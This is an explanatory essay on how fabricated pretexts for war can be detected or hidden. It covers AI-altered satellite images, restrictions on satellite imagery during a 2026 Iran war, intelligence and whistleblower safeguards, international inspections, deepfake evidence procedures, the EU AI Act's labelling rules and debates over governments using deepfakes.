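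The same article describes another Russian misuse of satellite pictures. After an attack on the al-Quds hospital in Aleppo, Syria, in April 2016, the Russian defence ministry claimed the building looked no more damaged than it had in October 2015, but the new damage was visible in the ministry's own picture. The American Association for the Advancement of Science compared images from before and after the attack and dated the damage to between 25 and 29 April.

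In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down MH17 and for failing to investigate it properly, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The Lithuanian Ministry of Justice adds that the court found Russia had provided false and fabricated information. The ruling came almost eleven years after the press conference. Bellingcat's comparison had taken ten months, but the DigitalGlobe picture dated from the day of the crash, so someone could have bought it and made the same comparison much sooner.

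### Satellite images made with AI

Comparison with an archive also exposed a fake from the first days of the 2026 Iran war, when the Tehran Times published "before" and "after" pictures of what it said was a destroyed American radar in Qatar. DW found that the "before" picture was a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same image. It contained buildings that were missing from the "before" picture, and Google's detection tool found its SynthID watermark in it, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

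The accusation was still partly true, since Iran was causing the kind of damage for which the Tehran Times had published false evidence. AAP notes that genuine satellite images showed damage to the Bahrain base, including the white dome in the fake. Al Jazeera had also reported that two missiles hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar where the newspaper had said the radar was.

A picture of a ruined American base in Kuwait spread on 8 and 9 April. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found that it did not match satellite images of any American base in the country and that it too carried Google's watermark. Two days earlier, CBS News had reported that an Iranian attack had injured 15 Americans.

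Fabricated satellite pictures benefit from people's trust in open-source investigation. Tal Hagin, an analyst who tracks false war imagery, told AFP that satellite pictures had helped people get around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that fabricators now exploit that trust. The Decoder describes social media accounts that pose as open-source investigators and present AI-generated images as their findings.

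Software that detects fake satellite images is at an early stage. Many deepfake detectors look for problems with skin or blinking, which satellite images don't show. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes detectors trained on about 134,000 satellite images, which learned to recognise signs such as unnatural changes in terrain. But the Tehran Times fake was a real image with altered parts, and researchers have few good datasets for testing detectors on that kind of edit. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing datasets either don't mark the altered area or consist of wholly generated images. Its prototype dataset has 30 altered images and 30 real ones, enough to start research but too few to show that a detector is reliable.

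Comparing an image with archived ones can reveal where and when its background was photographed, but checking whether a particular dome is still intact requires a picture taken since the supposed attack. Such pictures became much harder to get in the spring of 2026.

### The images withheld during the Iran war

Planet Labs, a Californian company, operates more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the world's land once a day. In the first week of the war, news organisations used its pictures to reveal damage to American bases and to investigate the school strike in Minab. On 6 March, Planet Labs imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Arana (2026) reported on 10 March, in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, that the company had extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran to the area. On 4 April, the company told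 customers that it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request, according to Shakil (2026) of Reuters.

*Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reproduces the email in which Planet described the request as voluntary and addressed to all satellite imagery providers. Planet backdated the restriction to 8 March and said it would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, its main American competitor, also restricted access but said it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request from Washington.

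Planet's stated reason was that Iran might use the images to find and attack American and allied forces. This is a serious concern, since a recent picture of a base can show where aircraft are parked. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had satellite images of its own. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite one did. He guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. His guess has some support, since old pictures of a bombed school are of little use for targeting.

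The restrictions lasted in some form into the winter, but their exact course is unclear. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East images, and Reuters later published a Planet image of a Saudi airport dated 18 September. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) describes November restrictions on wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces were officially stationed. Planet may have tightened its rules again or never lifted all of them.

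European images remained available but arrived later. The EU's Copernicus programme normally publishes images free of charge within hours. In July, at Washington's request, EU member states agreed to delay images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). Each pixel in the sharpest images from the programme's Sentinel-2 satellites is 10 metres across. A burnt warehouse is visible at that resolution, but a Buk launcher is only about one pixel long.

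Investigators made up for some of the missing pictures. Bellingcat mapped damage with data from Sentinel-1, a European satellite whose radar works at night and through cloud. Other journalists bought pictures from the French company Airbus or estimated where smoke came from by combining weather data with videos.

The Washington Post used pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated media. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Post's reporters identified the locations shown in 128 images, checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 imagery, and laid the Iranian images over older Planet pictures to identify individual buildings. They found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. The Iranian pictures appeared genuine, although their publishers had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Iran had also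 left out ten damaged structures that the Post found in Planet's older images.

An image more than a year old, still on Google Earth despite the restrictions, exposed the Bahrain fake. That complicates the account in Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist, which links the fake to the restrictions and says there was no readily available baseline. The restrictions did deprive investigators of recent pictures, which would have shown the actual state of the base. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened.

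The restrictions are especially worrying if the accuser is the country where the companies are based. American satellite firms depend heavily on government contracts, and their licences let the government order them to withhold pictures. It had never formally used that power, because a request was enough. An American administration that invented an attack could likewise ask them to withhold pictures showing that there was no damage. It would have less influence over foreign operators. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). A Chinese company had published images of American military activity during the war. But Western audiences might not believe a Chinese picture that contradicted Washington.

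### Shutdowns and closed borders

Governments can prevent people from checking claims without using AI. Iran responded to an uprising at the start of 2026 by barring most Western media and cutting off nearly all communications. By May, CJR described the blackout as the longest in history. Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. In such places, a lack of videos is weak evidence that nothing happened.

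An internet shutdown can also harm the government that orders it. If a neighbour falsely accuses Iran of firing from a particular town during a shutdown, residents who heard no launch can't go online to say so. Foreign seismic stations and satellites would still work, but they might miss a single rocket, so the lack of a detection would not disprove the accusation. The Iranian government could deny it, but few outsiders would believe the denial.

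Closed borders delay the checks that require someone to be present. A satellite can photograph a crater, but an inspector has to be there to collect fragments, examine the wounded and speak to witnesses in private. If the accuser controls the area, it can also remove or add debris before inspectors arrive.

### Invented, staged and exaggerated attacks

Physical checks work best against an attack that exists only in media, because none of the traces a real attack would leave should be there. PolitiFact found no credible reports that Iran had sunk the USS Abraham Lincoln, and the ship in a video of the supposed attack did not have the same lines as the real carrier. A carrier has a crew of several thousand, so a real sinking would also have led to a huge rescue and left thousands of families anxious for news. A skirmish in a closed border zone would leave far fewer traces to look for, and AI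 can supply the footage that an invented one used to lack.

AI changes much less about a staged attack. A bomb that a government plants on its own railway produces a real crater, casualties and a tremor. Checking for these traces would only confirm that there had been an explosion. Investigators have to find out who caused it, from the type of explosive, the direction of fire or the movements of guards beforehand. AI might provide a fake recording in which the enemy admits to the attack, but the physical evidence would be no different from what it was at Mukden in 1931.

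The hardest case is a small real incident that someone has used synthetic material to exaggerate or blame on the wrong party. Suppose a drone wounds two soldiers at a border post, and their government uses synthetic pictures to claim that a barrage killed fifty. Residents heard explosions, satellite images show smoke and an ambulance reached the hospital. If a resident would report explosions 95 per cent of the time after a barrage and 90 per cent of the time after a single drone strike, the report is only about 1.06 times as likely after a barrage. Both sides can cite it, but it hardly helps to distinguish their stories.

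Investigators have to measure the scale of the attack as well as confirm that it happened. They can count craters, burnt buildings, hospital admissions and funerals, and ask for the names of the fifty dead. To find out who sent the drone, they also need its wreckage or a radar track, and the accusing government may be the only one that has either. Proving that one picture is synthetic doesn't establish how large the attack was or who launched it, and a fact-checker who announces it may seem to deny that anyone was hurt.

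Such counts take time even when the sites are well known. The Washington Post published its tally of damage at American bases on 6 May, more than nine weeks after the war began.

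## Which safeguards could expose a fabricated pretext before a war begins?

In the American cases from Tonkin to Curveball, early doubts about the evidence stayed inside an agency or became public only after Congress had voted. To work in time, a safeguard has to get the evidence, and any dissent about it, to people who can still refuse to take part. Governments have tried many of the methods below, often after a war had shown why they were needed.

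### What legislators see before they vote

Congress passed the Tonkin resolution without seeing the intercepts. In October 2002 it had much better access to the intelligence on Iraq, but few members used it. Senators had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the American intelligence agencies, and members could read the classified version of about 90 pages in a secure room. It included a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Congressional aides later told The Washington Post that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. One who did, Senator Bob Graham, voted against the war. The public version left out many of the caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed.

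Access would therefore work better if the dissent came first and if more members had staff with clearance to read the file for them. Neither measure would catch an agency leaving awkward reports out of the file. An index of every relevant report, including those left out, would help. In October 1964, a list of all 59 reports on the night of 4 August would have shown that the NSA's chronology used only six. The list could have described each report in one line without revealing how the agency had intercepted the messages.

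Such an index would take analysts' time during a crisis and increase the risk of a leak. A dishonest agency could also leave reports off it. But several agencies usually hold copies, so more people would have to cooperate to hide a report. Officials who certified a false index would also find it harder to claim later that they had merely chosen the best evidence.

Legislators also need a vote on military action so that they can act on what they learn. British law does not require one, but after the Commons voted on Iraq in 2003, a convention developed that it should debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the government published a summary of its intelligence on a chemical attack in Syria, then lost a vote on military action by 285 to 272. The attack was real, so a better-informed legislature may still reject a true claim, especially if an earlier government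 has misled it. Theresa May ordered air strikes in Syria in 2018 and Rishi Sunak ordered them in Yemen in 2024, both without asking the Commons first. American presidents bombed Libya in 2011 and Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without authorisation from Congress.

### What changed after Iraq

A 2004 American law created a director of national intelligence to oversee the country's intelligence agencies. It also required someone in the director's office to hear analysts' complaints about political pressure. Rules from 2007 require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. The heads of the main agencies must also submit formal assessments of the sources behind an estimate's most important judgements.

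These reforms had an early success. In December 2007 the agencies published their conclusion that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Less than two months earlier, President Bush had linked the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran to a third world war. But analysts still work for people who can dismiss them. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council. The council had recently contradicted the Trump administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang, which the administration was using to justify deporting people under a wartime law. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

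In 2002, British defence analysts who specialised in chemical weapons thought the claims in the government's dossier on Iraq were too certain. Their superiors overruled them, citing a new report so secret that the analysts were not allowed to read it. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 concluded that the analysts should have seen the report. The government then appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, and MI6 strengthened its checks on sources.

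A 2013 law gave the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee more power to demand information, but ministers can still withhold some of it. The committee generally examines operations only after they end, so it is better placed to explain a deception than to prevent one. John Chilcot's public inquiry into the Iraq War took seven years and reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion.

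None of these reforms gives each important piece of intelligence a named custodian, an official who records where it came from, who has handled it and what doubts they raised, and who attaches any later warning. A custodian for the Niger papers would have had to explain why the CIA's copies were in a vault. A custodian for the second defector's report on mobile laboratories would have had to attach the DIA's warning that the defector was a fabricator. Police forces already keep such records for physical evidence. In an intelligence agency, they would take staff time and give ministers one more person to pressure. A custodian could still sign a false record, but an inquiry would then know whom to question.

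### Whistleblowers and records

An official who finds that the record is false needs to be able to report it to someone outside the chain of command. Under a 1998 US law, intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern", such as a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules forbid reprisals against staff who make these reports.

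Three weeks is longer than some past crises lasted, and the procedure can take longer still. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after consulting the Justice Department. The committees received it 44 days after it was filed. For claims that might lead to war, complainants could be allowed to go to both parties' committee leaders on the first day. Committee members might leak complaints, and some complaints would be mistaken. Those risks are acceptable if the committee can question the complainant and the custodian together before a vote.

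British officials have less protection if they go public. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN Security Council delegations. The Observer published it on 2 March 2003, 18 days before the invasion of Iraq. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act 1989 and dropped the case in 2004. Her leak shows that an insider can act before a war, though it did not disprove any claim about Iraqi weapons. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended an independent commissioner to investigate insiders' concerns and a public interest defence for people who disclose secrets, but the National Security Act 2023 included neither.

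Whistleblowers are more credible if the records still exist. An agency can make deletions visible by giving each entry in its log a hash, the short code used in content credentials, and including that hash in the next entry. If someone removes or alters an entry, the later hashes no longer match. Each day the agency would send the latest hash to a court, which could then detect tampering without seeing any secrets. Estonia has used linked hashes to protect government registers for more than a decade. The method is cheap, but it cannot preserve what officials never enter. In March 2025, for example, senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete themselves. Numbering records helps a little in detecting such gaps. Hanyok knew that some Tonkin material was missing partly because the NSA had numbered its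 reports.

### Joint inquiries and international inspectors

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, killing two fishermen. The Russians said they had seen Japanese torpedo boats, and British newspapers called for war. Within about a week, the two governments agreed to an inquiry by admirals from five countries under the 1899 Hague Convention. The admirals concluded in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation.

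The inquiry worked because neither government wanted to fight. It also gave Russia a way to accept an embarrassing finding from a panel that included one of its own admirals. Finland proposed a similar inquiry after Mainila, and the Soviet Union ignored the proposal. Later investigations used better science but were not always faster.

| Incident | Investigators | Time to published findings | What they found | Foreign retaliation before the findings |
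|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Admirals from five countries | 4 months | No torpedo boats had been present | None |
| Sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan, 2010 | South Korea with experts from four other countries | 8 weeks | A North Korean torpedo sank it | None |
| Ghouta chemical attack, Syria, 2013 | A UN team | 26 days | Rockets had carried sarin, with no finding on who fired them | None |
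| Douma chemical attack, Syria, 2018 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Almost 11 months | Probable use of chlorine, with no finding on who used it until 2023 | American, British and French air strikes after a week |

The UN inspectors were relatively quick at Ghouta because they were already in Damascus to investigate earlier incidents. They still took five days to reach the site, and their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The OPCW team reached the Douma site two weeks after the attack, a week after the air strikes. Permanent teams with transport and a standing right of entry would save time, but they would cost money even in years when they weren't needed.

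The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. UN fact-finding missions normally need the host country's consent. The Security Council can order an investigation, but any of its five permanent members can veto it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks.

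Refusing an inspection is suspicious, but it does not prove guilt. South Korea refused to let a North Korean team examine the Cheonan evidence, although it had invited foreign experts to take part in the investigation. A government may also have real secrets near the site. A fair rule would let the government propose a different neutral team, but not refuse every team.

Inspectors could report sooner if governments had to hand over their evidence by a deadline. The IAEA waited months to receive the Niger papers, then took 31 days to check and report on them. At the same speed, it could have reported in early November 2002, more than four months before the invasion, if it had received them the day Burba took them to the embassy. Congress would already have voted by then. The United States could reasonably have objected that sharing some evidence reveals its sources, but that concern applied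 less to these papers, which came from a man trying to sell them to a magazine.

A hotline can save time at the start of a crisis. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, using written messages to avoid misunderstandings. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty during the 1967 war, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. A written line with agreed codes is also harder to imitate than a telephone call, now that voices can be cloned. But a hotline cannot show which side is telling the truth, and it works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Against a fabricated pretext, a hotline is mainly useful for passing on information that inspectors can check, such as the location of every gun near a border.

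### Could an international body verify videos?

No international inspectorate examines disputed video the way the OPCW examines suspected chemical weapons. In July 2025, a UN initiative brought standards bodies together to work on media authenticity. According to Biometric Update, the goal is for digital content to be "traceable, trustworthy, and ethically produced". Common standards make a file's history easier to read, but they don't settle whether a particular video shows an attack.

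A media inspectorate could be modelled on the OPCW's laboratory system, in which a sample is split and sent to at least two approved laboratories in different countries. The inspectorate could send the original file to several teams, which would work separately and publish their methods and verdicts. It would need the original rather than a copy from social media, and the right to question whoever filmed it. The accusing government could refuse to cooperate, and the inspectors might often have to report that they could not tell whether the file was genuine. A report that they had asked for the original and not received it would still be useful to an ally deciding whether to send troops.

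Such a body would have little international law to enforce. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Nasu cites a 1936 convention that forbids broadcasts of false information likely to harm "good international understanding", but few states belong to it. A fake video could break the rule against intervention in another country's affairs if it coerced that country. Propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens would be less clearly illegal. Criminal penalties for making fakes do not deter a state from making its own, because that state enforces the penalties.

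### A three-stage test for disputed evidence

Courts have to decide how to proceed when someone calls a recording fake and nobody can immediately establish whether it is. In 2026, Dashti proposed a procedure for the International Criminal Court that assigns a task to each participant. He calls the claim that an item may be AI-made "synthetic doubt."

First, the side presenting a piece of evidence explains where it came from, how it was collected and stored, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. That side must also disclose any known AI editing and any content credentials or watermarks it can reasonably obtain. A recording of an order to commit a crime needs a more detailed history than a picture used as background.

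The other side then has to give a specific reason for doubt, such as a broken chain of custody, two inconsistent versions, or a documented detector result for a particular face. Saying that deepfakes exist is not enough, and neither is a missing credential or a screenshot of a detector's score. If the side that presented the evidence holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering its disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague.

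Finally, the judges choose a response in proportion to how doubtful and how important the item is. They can order more disclosure or an expert examination, ask for corroboration, or give the item less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases.

A defendant might complain that having to give reasons shifts the burden of proof. Dashti compares the requirement to an existing rule that makes defendants give notice of an alibi but still leaves the prosecution to prove its case. No chamber of the court has yet ruled on a full objection of this kind.

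Before a war, the accusing government would first have to support its accusation with evidence, as the International Court of Justice required of the United States in the Oil Platforms case. The accused state, opposition legislators or allies could then object. With no court to rule on the dispute, a parliamentary committee with technical advisers could do so, or an allied council could before committing troops. Either would need a deadline of days and a rule that an accusation loses weight if the government withholds the original file without a good reason. A rule against vague objections would also help, because a government accused with genuine footage could no longer stop the discussion by saying that the pictures "are AI".

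Even then, the procedure would be weakest against staged attacks. Dashti acknowledges that it "cannot solve staged events" in which the recording is authentic. Footage of the burnt car in the Donbas would have passed a check for AI. A committee would have to apply the same three steps to the whole accusation and ask the government to show both that nobody had altered the film and who had carried out the attack.

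### How sure should a commander be?

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva instead set numerical standards, which rise with the harm a mistake could do. Their model order for military forces requires 95 per cent certainty that a digital item is authentic for force in a populated area, 85 per cent for force in an uninhabited area and 70 per cent for reversible measures without force. If certainty falls below the standard, the commander must postpone using force and keep checking. The unit logs every assessment with a time and a hash. If doubtful footage seems to show medical staff or surrendering soldiers, the presumption is that force is forbidden.

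This is a sensible principle, but the proposed scoring system does not fit it. The system gives scores from 0 to 1 for a signed record of origin, a watermark and a cryptographic proof that an approved AI model made the item. It multiplies each score *s* by a weight *w* and combines them:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*s*₁)(1 − *w*₂*s*₂)(1 − *w*₃*s*₃)

For force in a populated area the weights are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. If all three scores are perfect, *L* is 1 − 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.73. The proposal's method for courts turns *L* into a likelihood ratio, *L*/(1 − *L*), which is about 2.7 here. Applying the same conversion to the military standards gives these results:

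| Response | Required certainty | Result with perfect scores, starting from an even chance | Starting estimate needed to meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in a populated area | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Force in an uninhabited area | 85% | 72% | 69% |
| Reversible measures without force | 70% | 71% | 48% |

A commander with no prior opinion could therefore never meet either standard for using force, however good the marks on the file were. A genuine photograph from a camera that signs its pictures would score even lower, with an *L* of only 0.55, because it would have no generator's watermark and no proof from an AI model. An openly marked AI image could score higher, because the system tests whether the marks on an item are sound, not whether the event happened.

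The tests have the same limit. All 12,000 items were AI-generated, and the researchers measured how often the system could still find their marks. It recognised 92 per cent after ordinary editing and compression, but 41 per cent after deliberate attempts to remove the marks. With the signed records alone, recognition fell from almost 100 per cent to zero after ordinary editing. These results are little help to a commander deciding whether to trust unsigned footage from a villager's phone.

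The two proposals also treat such footage differently. Dashti normally regards a missing credential as neutral, while the scoring formula gives an item with no marks an *L* of zero. Rejecting unmarked footage would be a serious mistake in a war crimes trial, where it may be the only evidence. It would do less harm before a war of choice, because the commander can look for other evidence before using force.

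A cabinet using percentages to decide whether to go to war would have to estimate the probability that the whole accusation is true. Suppose a video is 95 per cent likely to be authentic. If it is authentic, there is an 80 per cent chance the attack was not staged, and if it was not staged, an 80 per cent chance the accused country did it. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 61 per cent. These estimates would be rough guesses, and a leader who wanted war could guess high. Writing them down with reasons would at least let dissenting analysts say which estimate they disputed.

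### What AI companies could keep and share

Company records exposed covert operations in 2026 only because the companies had not deleted them. Keeping all such records for years would expose millions of innocent users to hackers and official demands for their data. In May 2025 an American judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, and its general duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

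Under the Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty, authorities can order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days while they seek permission to read it. A similar order after a suspicious attack could cover a few accounts or one disputed video. A court or legislative committee would also need the right to request one, because the government demanding war should not be the only party that can. These orders would not cover an AI model that a ministry runs on its own computers.

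Companies also need staff who can answer urgent questions on a weekend. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, technology companies set up a protocol for alerting one another to such footage, and they used it after an attack in Halle, Germany, that October. Staff at a company that makes a video generator could check whether a disputed clip carried the company's watermark or matched something in its logs. A government could misuse these contacts to suppress genuine footage of its own violence. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing every official request once the crisis had passed, and by adding information to disputed videos instead of taking them down.

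### The EU's labelling law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must tell the audience that the content is artificial, in a way people can notice without special tools. The definition of a deepfake includes a realistic picture of a plausible event that never happened, so a fake picture of an attack on a real town would count. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

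AI generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That period has now ended, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but left the substance of the labelling duties unchanged.

The law has large gaps as a safeguard against fabricated pretexts. It does not cover people who make deepfakes for personal use. Someone who only passes on another person's AI-made video does not have to label it, though the Commission's guidelines encourage them to keep existing marks, according to the law firm William Fry. The most important gap is Article 2(3), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so an army could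 make a fake with its own generator without breaking this law.

The exemption's limits are uncertain because it covers national security, which is hard to separate from public security, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog. A commercial generator may also mark its output for every customer, including ministries, so the law could help expose a fabricator who forgets to check for marks, as the companies' logs exposed a careless one. But the law also makes labels more common on honest AI material, which could lead viewers to trust anything unlabelled.

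### When democracies want to use deepfakes

Labels do not help if the government that should enforce them has decided to deceive. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), Byman, Gao and colleagues listed justifying wars among the ways states could use deepfakes. They advised democracies to be wary of the technology but expected those countries' security services to want it anyway. They therefore proposed an international code of conduct and, in the United States, a "Deepfakes Equities Process".

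The idea of a deepfake review comes from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which American agencies decide what to do when one of them finds an unknown software flaw. An intelligence agency may want to exploit the flaw, while others may want the manufacturer to repair it before criminals find it. A deepfake review would similarly include the departments that a deception might harm. Diplomats, for example, could explain how exposure of the deception would affect the country's credibility.

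Two months later, The Intercept (2023) reported that US Special Operations Command was seeking deepfake technology for deception campaigns abroad, even though the American government had long warned others about deepfakes. A response from West Point's Modern War Institute questioned whether this was hypocrisy. Deceiving an enemy's troops is lawful and has been done since ancient times, so a government can consistently warn about deepfakes and seek them for this purpose. But a video made for enemy soldiers can reach the deceiver's own voters within minutes.

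*Government Use of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, March 2024) lists seven factors for officials to consider before using a deepfake, including the audience, the possible harm, the law and how easily someone could trace the fake to the government. It concludes that democracies should generally not use deepfakes, because discovery would damage their credibility, but allows for rare exceptions. Considering traceability could backfire, because a fake that is hard to trace would seem safer to approve.

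The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a later Special Operations Command wish list that still included offensive deepfakes, along with software that could "suppress dissenting arguments" and gather information on people trying to discredit American messages. Those people could include the fact-checkers who expose a fabricated pretext. A spokesman replied that the Defense Department's rules require human oversight and that the operations do not target the American public. He did not mention a review by other departments.

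Such a review would help guard against a pretext because more people would know about the plan and could object, resign or leave a written dissent. Operation Northwoods, for example, stopped when it reached civilian leaders. But a review would not bind a president who controlled every department in it, so it should include a few legislators from both parties and keep a record that the president cannot delete. It should also forbid outright any deepfake meant to persuade the country's own public or legislature to go to war, since a democratic government has no legitimate use for one.

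### A real attack that needs a fast answer

When missiles are hitting a country's airfields, Article 51 does not require its pilots to wait for an inspector's permission before shooting back. They have evidence from radar tracks, damaged runways and incoming missiles, so a disputed video hardly matters. Most of the safeguards above concern the next decision, whether to start a longer war against whoever the government blames.

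NATO separated these decisions in 2001. On 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the allies agreed to treat them as an attack on all members if they proved to have been directed from abroad. American officials presented their evidence, and on 2 October NATO announced the condition had been met. The bombing of Afghanistan began five days later. The public did not see all the evidence, but 18 other governments had made their support depend on it, and the check took less than three weeks.

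Delay can still be dangerous, because a guilty state can ask for an inquiry to gain time to destroy evidence or move its forces. After gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. India did not accept the offer, and it struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Neither the offer nor the refusal shows whether India's accusation was true. But in the 15 days between the attack and the strikes, a team with guaranteed access might have examined weapons, communications and witnesses, even if it could not have finished its investigation.

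The deadline should therefore be short, and the lack of a verdict should not automatically forbid self-defence. A government that acts before the checks are complete would have to preserve the evidence, publish what it can, and ask its legislature for permission again after a fixed period. A fabricator could exploit this by creating an emergency and using force within hours. The second vote would then come after people had died, but it could still stop the war from growing.

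### A government that controls the evidence and wants war

Safeguards are harder to apply when the leader ordered the fabrication, controls the site and appoints the custodian. If he can also dismiss inspectors general and control the legislature, domestic safeguards become formalities. Neither Germany in 1939 nor the Soviet Union had a parliament that could have demanded the files. The Japanese officers at Mukden did not tell their own government about their plot.

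The remaining safeguards are evidence and consent that the leader does not control. Foreign companies hold some logs and satellite images, and neighbours have their own seismic stations and radar. Governments can disclose intelligence in advance, as the United States did in 2022, to warn people before the fabrication appears. Allies can also refuse the use of their bases, airspace and troops unless they see the evidence. On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament failed to approve the passage of American troops who were to invade Iraq from the north, and the United States changed its plan and invaded from the south.

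Turkish legislators acted for many reasons, possibly including doubts about American intelligence. Their vote still shows that a foreign parliament can withhold something an invader needs, but also how little that may achieve against a much stronger country. A government could go to war the same night, before any of these people had received a file to check, if it had enough troops, needed no allies and did not care whether outsiders believed it.
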